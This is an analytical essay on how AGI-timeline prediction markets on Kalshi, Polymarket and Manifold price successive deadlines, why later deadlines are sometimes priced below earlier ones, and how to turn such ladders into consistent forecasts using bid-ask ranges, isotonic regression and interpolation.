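About $10.6 million of the profit came from trading Yes and No on the same contract, and $29 million came from markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes. To find separate markets with linked outcomes, Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs about the American election. It flagged 1,576 pairs as dependent, of which 13 met their definition after a formal test and a manual check. They found that traders had exploited five of the 13, and the four profits they report add up to about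 $95,000, or 0.24% of the total.

This could mean that traders seldom look for inconsistencies between separate markets, or that they seldom had much to gain from trading on them. Most of the opportunities Saguillo and colleagues detected in the linked election markets came when little money was available, and the maximum profit averaged around $100.

To limit the number of comparisons, Saguillo and colleagues paired only markets with the same end date, so they never compared two deadlines on the same date ladder. Their method could not have found an inversion between "before 2030" and "before 2031", however large, so the small total for linked markets is not evidence that ladders are consistent.

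The $39.6 million also depends on what counts as arbitrage. Gebele and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424. They left out trades in Yes and No on the same contract because the two sides share one order book. They also required stronger evidence that a user had bought the contracts as a set. The larger figure probably includes some people who built their positions for other reasons.

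### Getting the dollar back at once

Gebele and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether the wait itself lets inconsistencies persist. They studied Polymarket events in which exactly one of several outcomes can win. In an event with outcomes A, B and C, a No share in A and a No share in B together pay one dollar for certain and a second dollar if C wins. Polymarket lets a trader exchange this pair immediately for a dollar in cash and a Yes share in C. It offers no such exchange in the opposite direction, so someone who buys Yes on all three outcomes for less than a dollar has to hold the shares until the event settles.

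If having to wait deters traders, pricing errors that they can cash in immediately should be rarer than errors that require waiting. Gebele and colleagues replayed the order books for sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026 and found 36 episodes in which traders could cash in immediately and 2,098 in which they would have had to wait.

The difference in profits is even greater. In a separate record of trades going back to Polymarket's early years, traders made an estimated $1.086 million by converting their contracts immediately and only $32,283 by assembling complete sets and holding them for settlement. The larger figure excludes a suspicious burst of conversions that made $381,748 in seven minutes, and it depends partly on estimated prices for shares that traders kept after converting.

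The two kinds of error could differ for other reasons, since the comparison isn't an experiment. One result also doesn't fit the explanation well. Since late 2022, people have made slightly more by holding complete sets of No until settlement ($14,445) than by holding complete sets of Yes ($14,199), although they could have converted the No sets immediately. Gebele and colleagues suggest that these traders may have bought shortly before settlement, when there was little to gain from converting. Still, 2,098 against 36 is a large difference, and it suggests that few people would want to lock up a dollar for years on an AI ladder.

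Kalshi has a feature that could remove this wait. Traders who turn it on get guaranteed payouts back as soon as they buy the contracts, according to Kalshi's *Collateral Return*. It covers "directional" groups, in which one outcome implies another, as more than three million airport check-ins implies more than one million. A date ladder has the same structure. Kalshi lists better pricing across related markets as one benefit of returning collateral early.

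If the AGI ladder is eligible, the trader with 100 pairs pays $99.05 and immediately gets $100 back. She has made 95 cents, and she still receives another $100 if the first announcement comes in 2030. Because her money isn't tied up, the 4% interest she could earn elsewhere no longer matters, and she can use the same money for the next 100 pairs.

Kalshi decides whether each event is eligible for early repayment and can't change that once anyone has placed an order that rests or trades. The feature is off by default for new users, and turning it on may prevent them from selling the positions later. A trader would have to check that the AGI ladder is eligible before relying on early repayment. Early repayment also doesn't reduce the fees or relieve the shortage of contracts. Even if she got all her money back at once, 1,500 pairs would earn her only $14.38.

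## What do the inconsistencies reveal about liquidity and attention?

The best benchmark for the AI ladders comes from Fan and colleagues, who found inversions of more than 2 cents on only 0.6% of ladder-days (one ladder on one day). Kalshi's any-company AGI ladder had an inversion of that size in two of four captures. Part of this difference may come from how Fan and colleagues selected prices.

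Fan and colleagues grouped Polymarket's questions on conflicts by deleting the date from each, so that questions about an American strike on Iran by February and by March fell into one group. This produced 338 groups, or ladders, with 1,551 contracts. At midnight each day they recorded every open contract's last trade, leaving out trades below a dollar and suspected wash trades, in which linked accounts trade with each other without changing what they hold. A contract entered the sample only if it had traded in the previous three days, and a ladder entered only if at least two of its deadlines passed that test. 282 ladders qualified on at least one day.

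The three-day rule suits a study of what traders currently believe, but it removes most stale prices, like the one behind the January 2030 inversion on Kalshi's ladder. A rung that nobody trades for four days drops out of the count, along with any inversion it causes. The 0.6% rate therefore applies to ladders that people are actively trading.

Kalshi's ladder is also longer. Its thirteen rungs form 12 pairs of neighbouring deadlines, while the Polymarket ladders average between four and five contracts, or about 3.6 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to be out of order, Polymarket's 0.6% would become roughly 2% for a ladder as long as Kalshi's. Kalshi's ladder was out of order in two of four captures, which is still far more than 2%, though the sample is tiny.

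### Whether and when

Even a ladder with no inconsistencies may contain little information about when the event will happen. Fan and colleagues tested this by splitting each ladder's forecast into two parts. The last rung's price gives the probability that the event happens by the final deadline. Dividing an earlier rung's price by the last rung's gives the probability that, if the event happens by the final deadline, it happens by the earlier one. In the Iran example, the prices of 20% for 28 February and 75% for 31 December implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of December and, if one came by then, a 27% chance that it would come by the end of February.

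The study scores a forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the ladder had only these two rungs, the forecast would score log₂ 0.20, or −2.3, for the strike on 28 February. Most of that penalty comes from when the strike happened (log₂ 0.27, or −1.9), and the rest from whether it happened (log₂ 0.75, or −0.4).

Fan and colleagues then compared each part with a forecast that lacked the market's information. To predict whether an event would happen, they used the share of similar ladders whose event happened. To predict when, they kept the market's overall probability but gave every day the same chance. Prices beat the first forecast by 0.25 bits per ladder-day, where one bit is the gain from knowing a fair coin toss in advance. They beat the second by only 0.04 bits, so about an eighth of the information in prices concerned the date. The 0.04-bit gain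 is uncertain because the ladders came from only 45 separate conflicts, and its range of plausible values includes zero.

In the conflict ladders, nearly all of the information about dates came from days when the price for the last deadline was 50% or more. When it was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than a constant daily chance did. In April, the price for the last deadline was about 61% in Kalshi's any-company ladder and 44% in its OpenAI ladder, so by this standard the any-company prices were more likely to be informative about timing. The comparison is loose because the conflict ladders usually covered weeks or months, while the AI ladders cover years.

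Higher-volume contracts were also not clearly better at predicting an event one day ahead, after Fan and colleagues controlled for event type and time to the deadline. Yet traders' combined gains and losses were larger on when events would happen ($836 million) than on whether they would ($662 million). Fan and colleagues estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% of accounts active in at least five ladders had real skill at timing. Among accounts that profited from timing, the top 1% took 80% of the profit.

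High volume on a date ladder is therefore poor evidence that its prices contain much information about the date. An inversion is more useful because it shows that something is wrong with at least one rung, but several problems can cause an inversion.

### Four causes and the traces they leave

One should check the data before looking for a cause. Gebele and colleagues monitored Polymarket's live feed and traced isolated mismatches between the Yes and No order books to updates that arrived out of sync. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* found that a long wait for payment can also lower the price of a contract with a distant deadline. If neither explains why a later deadline is priced below an earlier one, four causes remain.

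| Cause | Trace | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thin order book | Wide spreads and few contracts on offer, with no executable inversion | Bids, asks and quantities on all rungs at the same moment |
| Neglect | One rung unchanged after news that moved the others | The times of each rung's last trade and last new quote, set against dated news |
| Disagreement | Recent trades on both rungs by different people | Trades labelled by account |
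| Different rules | A lasting gap in one direction, which jumps when someone edits a rule or a borderline case arises | The rule texts and their edit history |

The Kalshi ladder in April 2026 best fits the explanation of a thin order book. Its spreads were wide compared with the price differences between neighbouring rungs, and no pair of rungs offered a sure profit. The price of the July 2026 rung also jumped repeatedly without news, which fits the same explanation. Trades alternating between a bid near 6 cents and an ask near 15 cents would produce such jumps, whereas real changes of opinion would rarely reverse so neatly.

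Splitting a question into many deadlines makes thin order books more likely. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) calls this liquidity fragmentation across thresholds and lists it separately from traders' limited attention across related contracts. High total trading volume can hide thin liquidity. Risk.net's analysis, *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, found patchy liquidity despite nearly $100 billion in combined trading, although it looked at financial and economic contracts rather than AI.

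Low liquidity can also look like neglect. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied markets on live games, where the score shows everyone at once how the odds have changed. In liquid markets, prices adjusted to important moments fairly quickly. In thin ones, they moved too little at first and kept drifting in the right direction over the following minutes. Traders had apparently noticed the news, but the market was too thin for the price to reflect it fully. A thin market on one AI deadline might similarly lag behind those on neighbouring deadlines for a while after a major model release. But its price should at least start to move, whereas the price in a neglected market would not change.

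### A case of possible neglect

Traders may have neglected some of the deadlines in Manifold's market on the Hendrycks definition of AGI. Between October and December 2025, the prices for four deadlines changed and the prices for two did not.

| AGI before | October 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 19% | 12% | −7 |
| 2028 | 26% | 19% | −7 |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% | −5 |
| 2030 | 42% | 44% | +2 |
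| 2032 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 2035 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The market had 11 traders at both dates, and total trading had risen by only about 2,000 mana. The most likely explanation is that nobody bet on the last two rungs in those two months.

If traders' view of the years from 2030 onward had stayed the same, the rise from 42% to 44% for 2030 should have lifted the 2032 price to about 61% and the 2035 price to about 71%. Leaving those prices unchanged made each only a point too low. An unchanged price is weak evidence of neglect unless we know how far the news should have moved it.

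The changes had a larger effect on 2029. The chance that AGI arrives that year, if it hasn't arrived earlier, rose from 11% to 20% because the "before 2029" price fell while the "before 2030" price rose slightly. It seems likely that whoever bet against the early deadlines didn't work out what their bets implied for the later ones, though someone may instead have come to think that 2029 was nearly twice as likely as before.

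The prices stayed in order because those for the earlier deadlines fell while the later ones didn't change. Good news for AI would have been more likely to put them out of order. If excitement about a new model had raised the 2030 price by 20 points while nobody traded on 2032, the prices would have been 64% for 2030 and 60% for 2032. Inversions caused by neglect of the later deadlines should therefore appear mostly after news that raises expectations. If traders neglect the earlier deadlines instead, inversions should appear after disappointments, when the later prices fall below the earlier ones. Anyone with dated prices for a full set of deadlines could check this.

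### Disagreement and different rules

Disagreement alone can't produce an inversion. An optimist and a pessimist may differ by 50 points on the chance of AGI by 2030, but each must think it at least as likely by 2031. The 2031 price can fall below the 2030 price only if optimists set the price for 2030 and pessimists set it for 2031. If the inversion is executable, the optimists could buy Yes more cheaply in the 2031 market, and the pessimists could buy No more cheaply in the 2030 market. Both groups would have to be overlooking the other market, so an inversion of this kind also depends on limited attention.

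Disagreement could more easily explain an oddly shaped curve with no inversion. If people who expect AGI very soon trade the nearest deadlines and people with long timelines trade the distant ones, the price may rise steeply around the middle deadlines, where trading shifts from one group to the other. This could happen even if both groups traded every day.

A difference in rules should leave a steadier gap, because it lasts as long as both markets are open. But equivalent claims on different platforms also show persistent price differences, as Gebele and colleagues note, so a lasting gap alone doesn't prove that the rules differ. A borderline event would help show whether wording was responsible. If the head of an AI company said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, the price of a contract that accepts loose announcements should jump, while the price of a stricter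 one should hardly move. Rules are unlikely to cause inversions within Kalshi's ladder, because its rungs share nearly the same text, but they matter more for RemNi's series on Manifold.

### Which platforms have the data

Polymarket is the easiest place to separate these causes because its public blockchain records the accounts on both sides of every trade. Researchers could use those records to check whether the same people trade neighbouring deadlines and how long each deadline goes without a trade. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 52 days of Polymarket's order-book feed, with more than 30 billion updates from 385,198 markets. The feed shows which side of the book changed but doesn't reliably show who started a trade, so researchers have to get that from the blockchain.

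Polymarket has only one contract on an AGI announcement by OpenAI, so it has no ladder of deadlines to study. Kalshi has the long AI ladder but doesn't publish its traders' accounts as Polymarket does. Fan and colleagues had every Polymarket trade, but they still describe their work as measuring what prices revealed, without explaining why traders set them. For now, the causes of most AI inversions are still inferred from spreads and trade times.

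### Does one page keep the deadlines in order?

Listing deadlines together on a platform may help keep their probabilities in order, since anyone who opens the page can see if 2029 is priced above 2030. The Hendrycks market seems to support this, as its answers all share a page and were in order with only 11 traders.

Kalshi's any-company ladder is a counterexample. Its deadlines share a listing, yet PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI both displayed inversions there. Traders could see all these prices together, but they could not profit from a last-traded price that no current offer matched.

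Manifold doesn't enforce the order either. According to its help page, the answers to a multiple-choice question can sum to 100% or be independent. In a post on Manifold (2025), a user called Eliza describes the independent kind, known as Set markets, as multiple choice with "auto-balancing" turned off. Auto-balancing keeps the total at 100% by lowering the other answers when a bet raises one. A date ladder has to use independent answers, so a bet on 2030 doesn't change the price for 2032.

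A single market on the year AGI arrives, with auto-balancing on, would guarantee that later deadlines never have lower probabilities than earlier ones, because each deadline's probability would be the sum of the probabilities for the years up to it.

RemNi's series makes the hypothesis harder to judge. The markets have separate pages, but in April 2025 Manifold's page for the 2028 market also displayed the prices of all the others. In 21 of the 22 pairs of neighbouring deadlines still open, the later deadline's price was at least as high as the earlier one's. In the other pair, AGI before 2041 was at 82% and AGI before 2042 was at 81%, a difference that rounding could have exaggerated. The two prices were within a point of each other in nine of the 22 pairs, so random errors of even 2 points would probably have caused several more inversions.

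Perhaps traders used the list to keep the prices in order. If so, seeing the prices together may help even when the markets are separate. Alternatively, RemNi may have opened the distant markets with rising probabilities, and few people may have bet on them since. The prices alone don't distinguish these explanations.

The 0.6% benchmark can't separate the effect of trading from the effect of display, because Polymarket also tends to put a question's deadlines on one event page. Those ladders were both actively traded and displayed together, and Fan and colleagues had no ladders on separate pages for comparison. A fair test would compare ladders shown on one page with ladders split across pages, on the same platform and with similar trading and price spacing.

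Manifold's format may also discourage people from adding liquidity to its ladders. According to Eliza, Manifold divides an amount added to a Set market equally among the answers, then discards any shares that don't fit each answer's current probability. Suppose the 12% rung receives 100 mana, which becomes 100 Yes and 100 No shares. To keep the price at 12%, Manifold can use all the Yes shares but only 13.6 of the No shares. It discards the other 86.4, which are worth 76 mana. In December, about 42% of any mana added across all six rungs of the Hendrycks market would have been lost this way. The loss is greatest on the least likely deadlines, so adding liquidity to the early rungs is particularly expensive.

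### The forgotten market

A market can have plenty of money available to trade even when few people are paying attention to it. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2024 American election, describes a liquid Manifold market on whether Donald Trump would be president on 1 January 2026. According to the post, people had forgotten this market, and its price was 10 points higher than that of current markets on whether he would win the election.

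These markets covered two nested events rather than one event with several deadlines. In practice, Trump had to win the election to be president in January 2026, and he could still have died or left office after winning. The market on his presidency should therefore have had a slightly lower price than the market on his election. Its later payout would also have lowered its price, so the delay can't explain why it was higher.

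A thin market can't explain it either. On Manifold, a market maker keeps offering to trade even when nobody is watching, and a large pool increases the profit from correcting a mistake. The most likely cause is therefore a lack of attention. But the post mentions the case in only one sentence and doesn't give the two prices or how long the gap lasted, so the case serves mainly as an example.

The same post describes the opposite situation, in which many people read a price that very little money backed. In a market on how Kamala Harris would do with each possible running mate, its author spent 140 mana, worth 14 to 20 cents, to raise the figure for Gretchen Whitmer from 38% to 44%. Manifold's politics newsletter then devoted four paragraphs to Whitmer, citing the market as evidence that she was a serious candidate. How often people quote a price therefore doesn't show how many of them have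 checked it.

Real money ought to reduce such neglect, because people who have staked their savings have more reason to remember an old position, and professionals have more reason to search for mistakes. Traders would probably have noticed a 10-point error sooner in a large real-money election market.

Kalshi's any-company ladder, however, attracts very little trading even though it uses real money. The sure profit from correcting an inversion at its January 2030 rung would be very small. Real money draws traders' attention to an inconsistency only when the profit is large enough to be worth their time.

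A play-money market can have more people watching it than a real-money market. By May 2026, Manifold's market on AGI before 2027 had attracted 309 traders and about 230,000 mana of trading, worth roughly $230 to $330 at the 2024 price of mana. The number of people trading Kalshi's January 2030 contract is unknown, but its open interest of about $1,500 could belong to a handful of them. Curiosity and reputation may motivate people to revisit markets on distant AI questions as much as money does.

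### Order without information

A ladder can also be in order because nobody has thought about its individual deadlines. The constant-chance forecast that Fan and colleagues use for comparison never has an inversion, but by design it contains no information about the event's timing beyond the overall probability.

A trader could write a program to quote prices this way, choosing one yearly probability and calculating the price for every deadline from it. Kalshi's OpenAI prices in April implied a steady 13% chance a year from 2027 onward, much as such a program would produce. There is no evidence that a program set these prices, and traders may well have believed the yearly chance was steady. Either way, the two later prices provide no information about timing beyond that single yearly figure.

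If one program quotes a whole ladder, all the bids and asks should change together, even on rungs without trades, and the spreads should follow a regular pattern. But in April, the spreads on Kalshi's any-company ladder varied irregularly between 1 and 7 cents, and the bid for January 2031 was lower than the bid for January 2030. A single sensible formula would not have produced those quotes, so they are mild evidence that several people were setting the prices independently.

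Automated traders are already active on Manifold. One account that commented on the market for AGI before 2027, CalibratedGhosts, is run by what its operators describe as three copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, operating on their own since February 2026. They report finding mispriced weather markets by comparing prices with forecasts. The same method would work on an AI ladder, where a program could copy Metaculus' curve onto Manifold's deadlines. Manifold's probabilities would then rise smoothly from one deadline to the next, but they would contain only what Metaculus' forecasters already knew, so agreement between the two sites would not be independent confirmation.

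The shape of a curve can be misleading for the same reason. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reads Manifold's AGI prices as a cumulative distribution and argues that the shape is right, with the probability rising quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. It gives the sensible reason that AGI may be harder than expected if it takes that long.

RemNi's series had a similar shape in April 2025, but some of its prices are hard to take seriously as forecasts. The prices for AGI before 2036, 2037, 2038, 2039 and 2040 were 76%, 77%, 78%, 79% and 80%. They could have come from hundreds of careful bets or from one person adding a percentage point for each year. Over the next seven months, the price for AGI before 2029 fell from 50% to 25%. Looking up how many people had bet on the distant markets, and when, would show whether those prices deserved more confidence than one person's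 guess.

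## How can an inconsistent ladder be turned into a usable forecast?

The first step is to check that the rungs belong to the same ladder, which means they share a resolution rule apart from the date and their prices come from the same moment. It is better to leave out a rung with a different rule or an older price and estimate that date from its neighbours. The next step is to record the bid and the ask for each rung instead of a single price. The ladder is consistent if a curve that never falls can pass through every bid-ask range.

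### Does a rising curve fit?

A rising curve fits between the bids and asks at every deadline unless the bid for an earlier deadline exceeds the ask for a later one. One can check this by going through the deadlines in order and comparing each ask with the highest bid so far, because a rising curve must stay at or above that bid from then on. When there are no fees, an inversion is executable under the same condition that rules out a rising curve.

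Kalshi's any-company ladder of 8 April 2026 passes the test, despite the three inversions in its last trades. The test also narrows the ranges of two rungs. The January 2030 contract had a bid of 61 cents and an offer of 62 cents, so the probability before January 2029 can't exceed 62%, and the probability before January 2031 can't be below 61%.

| Announcement before | Bid and ask | Range for a rising curve |
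|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 59–63 | 59–62 |
| January 2030 | 61–62 | 61–62 |
| January 2031 | 59–64 | 61–64 |

The ranges for the other ten deadlines stay as they were. When a curve fits, one should report these ranges, even if the midpoints are out of order. In the earlier example, one rung has a bid of 14 and an ask of 20, and the next has a bid of 13 and an ask of 17. The midpoints fall from 17 to 15. Someone might correct this by setting both to 16, but that would imply no chance of the event happening between the two deadlines. The quotes allow 14% for the first deadline and 17% for the second, so the chance in between could be as high as 3%.

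The range isn't a confidence interval. A bid of 61 and an ask of 62 mean that nobody is currently offering to trade between those prices, which could be true of a market with three participants. Traders may be far less certain than a one-cent spread suggests.

### Isotonic regression by hand

Some sources, including Manifold, Metaculus' question groups and PredictMarketCap's March listing, show only one number per deadline. A ladder from these sources fails the test if any later deadline has a lower probability than an earlier one.

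Isotonic regression replaces the probabilities with a set that never decreases from one deadline to the next, chosen to minimize the sum of the squared changes. If four separate Manifold markets put the chance of AGI by successive deadlines at 42%, 50%, 70% and 66%, the method leaves the first two unchanged and replaces each of the last two with their average, 68%.

1. Compare each figure with the next. The only fall is from 70 to 66.
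2. Pool those two, which means replacing both with their average, 68.
3. Compare the pooled figure with the one before it. Since 68 is above 50, the procedure ends.

The result is 42%, 50%, 68% and 68%. The squared changes sum to 2² + 2² = 8, whereas moving only one of the two figures by 4 points would give 16. Pooling sometimes creates a new fall. In the ladder 42%, 67%, 70% and 60%, the last two figures average 65%, which is below 67%, so the last three have to be pooled, which gives about 65.7% for each.

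With equal weights, the regression can't increase the ladder's total squared error, however the questions resolve. The table gives this error for the last two deadlines, counting a Yes as 1 and a No as 0.

| When AGI arrives | Error with 70% and 66% | Error with 68% and 68% |
|---|---|---|
| By the third deadline | 0.2056 | 0.2048 |
| Between the third and fourth | 0.6056 | 0.5648 |
| Later or never | 0.9256 | 0.9248 |

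This works because the outcomes can't go from Yes back to No at a later deadline either. The improvement is tiny unless AGI arrives between the two deadlines, and the forecast for a single deadline can still get worse. For example, if AGI came by the third deadline, 70% would have been a better forecast for that deadline than 68%.

### Which prices deserve more weight?

Equal weights make sense if the two prices are about equally reliable. If the last market has three times as much liquidity as the other, one might give it a weight of three. The pooled figure is then (70 + 3 × 66) / 4 = 67, and the ladder becomes 42%, 50%, 67% and 67%. The reason to weight by liquidity is that a more liquid market costs more to push away from a sensible price. This assumes that someone is watching the market, which was apparently not true of the forgotten Manifold market on Trump's presidency.

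The most recent trades may be the better guide after important news. If a strong model came out yesterday and only the third market has traded since, 70% is probably closer to what people now think. Giving the fourth market almost no weight would put both figures near 70%. Fan and colleagues use a simple version of this, a three-day cut-off. When two contracts share a deadline, they keep the one with more volume.

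The choice of weights doesn't affect the 42% and 50% figures, and any positive weights keep the pooled figure between 66% and 70%. Anyone unsure about the weights can try both 66% and 70% and see whether the conclusion changes.

Isotonic regression can't detect an error that leaves the prices in order. If traders were 15 points too optimistic about every deadline, or if nobody had updated any of the prices since a major release, it would leave the ladder unchanged. It also can't correct for contracts that forecast an announcement of AGI rather than AGI itself. Where contracts pay only at their deadlines, the settlement discount can put accurate prices in the wrong order, and pooling would then lower the earlier price when the later one needed raising.

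The flat step is also an artefact. Taken literally, a probability of 68% at both the third and fourth deadlines means that AGI can't arrive between them, which probably no trader believes. More accurately, the prices give no usable estimate for that period.

### Filling in the dates between deadlines

Kalshi's listed OpenAI ladder has no "before 2029" rung, but one can estimate it by assuming that the chance of an announcement is the same on every day between two deadlines. Let S(d) = 1 − F(d) be the probability that the event hasn't happened by d. For a date s between deadlines d₁ and d₂,

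S(s) = S(d₁) × (S(d₂) / S(d₁))^((s − d₁) / (d₂ − d₁)).

In June 2026 the contracts put the chance of an announcement at 29% before 2028 and 45% before 2030, so the chances of no announcement were 0.71 and 0.55. The end of 2028 is almost exactly halfway between the two deadlines, so the chance of no announcement by then is S = 0.71 × (0.55 / 0.71)^½ ≈ 0.625, which means a 37.5% chance of an announcement before 2029.

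A straight line would have given 37%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. It matters more when the probability rises a lot between two rungs. If the probability rose from 10% to 90%, assuming a constant daily chance would give 70% at the halfway point, while a straight line would give 50%.

The prices are consistent with any figure for 2029 between 29% and 45%. The 37.5% is a default for someone who knows of no reason to favour either year. If OpenAI had scheduled a major release for early 2028, a higher figure would be reasonable.

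There is some evidence that the default of a constant daily chance is hard to improve on. Fan and colleagues also tried a Weibull distribution fitted to how quickly other conflicts had developed, but it predicted dates less accurately. *ForesightFlow* estimates a separate constant rate for each category of event, such as military actions or regulatory decisions. AGI has no past cases from which to estimate a rate, so the rate has to come from the ladder's own prices.

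The same formula gives the chance of an event in the near future. In mid-June, "before 2027" was at 5% with about 200 days left, so the chance of an announcement within 30 days was 1 − 0.95^(30/200), or about 0.8%. Using the contract's 5% price as the 30-day chance would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

For the conflict ladders, Fan and colleagues compared these two ways of predicting an event within a week. The event followed within seven days 44.5% of the time when the interpolated probability was at least 50%, but only 24.1% of the time when the nearest suitable contract was at least 50%. The interpolated probability reached 50% much less often, so it predicted only 18.8% of the events, compared with 43.5% for the single contract. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than the formula. These results may not apply to the much longer AI ladders.

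### When is the median date?

The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. For Kalshi's any-company ladder in April, the midpoints between bid and ask were 49% for before April 2028 and 51.5% for before July 2028. Interpolating between them puts the median in early May 2028. But the bids and asks are consistent with any median in the eight months from the end of January to 1 October 2028. A curve through the highest values they permit reaches 50% at the start of that period, and a curve through the lowest reaches it at the end.

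The OpenAI ladder did not reach a median, since its last rung was at 45% in June. The prices implied that the median was after 2029, or that there was none because an announcement might never come. Naming a median date requires an assumption about the years after the last deadline.

| Assumed chance of an announcement after 2029 | Median date |
|---|---|
| 12% a year, as in 2028 and 2029 | September 2030 |
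| 6% a year | July 2031 |
| 3% a year | February 2033 |
| 8% in total, as in the split-population example | None |

All four assumptions fit the June prices equally well, so a reported median of 2030 or 2033 would mostly reflect the choice of tail. It is safer to report the probability at the last deadline, or the date when the curve reaches a lower probability, such as 25%. The June ladder reaches 25% in late October 2027 if one interpolates between the first two rungs.

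This problem is common even on ladders about events that did happen. Fan and colleagues looked at 50 such ladders one day before the event and took the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the predicted date. Eight ladders had no such deadline. For the other 42, the predicted date was typically 18 days after the event.

### Combining platforms

Averaging forecasts from different platforms may cancel some of their errors, because the platforms attract different forecasters. Before averaging, each platform's curve should have an estimate for every deadline, and its probabilities should never fall as the deadline gets later. Suppose one platform gives 40% before 2029 and 50% before 2030, while another has only a 2030 question, at 20%. Averaging the available numbers gives 40% for 2029 and 35% for 2030, an inversion that neither platform has.

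In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson avoids this by fitting a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two parameters, to each forecast of AGI. Every forecast then has a probability for every date. But a gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so fitting one means assuming that the event will happen at some point, which would be a poor assumption for OpenAI's announcement.

Atkinson then combines the curves with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each of the n probabilities p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 2% and 40% this gives about 10%, while the ordinary average is 21%. The choice between the two averages matters most when one forecaster considers an early date almost impossible. Atkinson's results were close to those of the other method he compared,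 though somewhat higher for the near and distant future and lower in between.

Goodheart Labs' AGI timelines dashboard combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one, which in 2026 had a median of 2031. A thinly traded rung on Kalshi or a small group of bettors on Manifold should have less influence on the combined date than on its own platform's forecast, and readers don't have to choose which site to trust.

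Combining the forecasts is difficult because the three sites' questions cover different events. The earlier figures for the end of 2029 were 71% for Kalshi's any-company contract, 44% for Manifold's Hendrycks market and about 36% for Metaculus' general AI question, which average 50%. Replacing Kalshi's any-company contract with its OpenAI contract, at 45%, lowers the average to 42%, even though no forecaster has changed their mind. An 8-point change at this date could easily move the combined median by a year. Anyone quoting such a median needs to know which questions went into it, how they were weighted, and how the combined curve was extended past Kalshi's last deadline.

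An average over different definitions can still be meaningful to a reader who doesn't know which of the three events will turn out to matter and gives each a one-third chance. For that reader, 50% is the probability that the event that matters happens before 2030. But few people who see a combined date of 2031 will interpret it this way, and the average is of little use to someone who needs to know whether AI will be able to do a particular job. For a specific question, the ladder with the closest definition is usually better, even if it has fewer traders. The combined date works best as a rough summary of opinion, with the separate curves shown beside it.

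### How to quote a price

PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (February 2026) reported a 42% probability on Kalshi that OpenAI "will achieve AGI before the year 2030", though the contract is only about an announcement. The article also took the price as a sign that sentiment was consolidating around "a late-decade arrival". A single price can't show this, because the 42% covers every year before 2030. In April, the same contract was at 44% and the one for before 2028 was at 26%, so more than half of the probability was for 2026 and 2027.

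A journalist or analyst who quotes such a price should state five things beside it:

- The rule, or at least what has to happen, by what date, and who decides.
- The time of the quote, since a major model release can make last week's price useless.
- The bid and the ask, or a note that the figure is a last trade.
- The open interest, so that readers can tell a market with a few thousand dollars in it from one with millions.
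- The prices for the deadlines before and after.

A short description of the January 2030 rung of Kalshi's any-company ladder could read: "On 8 April 2026, buyers on Kalshi were bidding 61 cents and sellers were asking 62 for a contract that pays $1 if any company announces before 1 January 2030 that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi decides whether an announcement counts. Traders held only about $1,500 of these contracts. Otherwise identical contracts were at 59 to 63 cents for a deadline one year earlier and 59 to 64 cents for one a year later."
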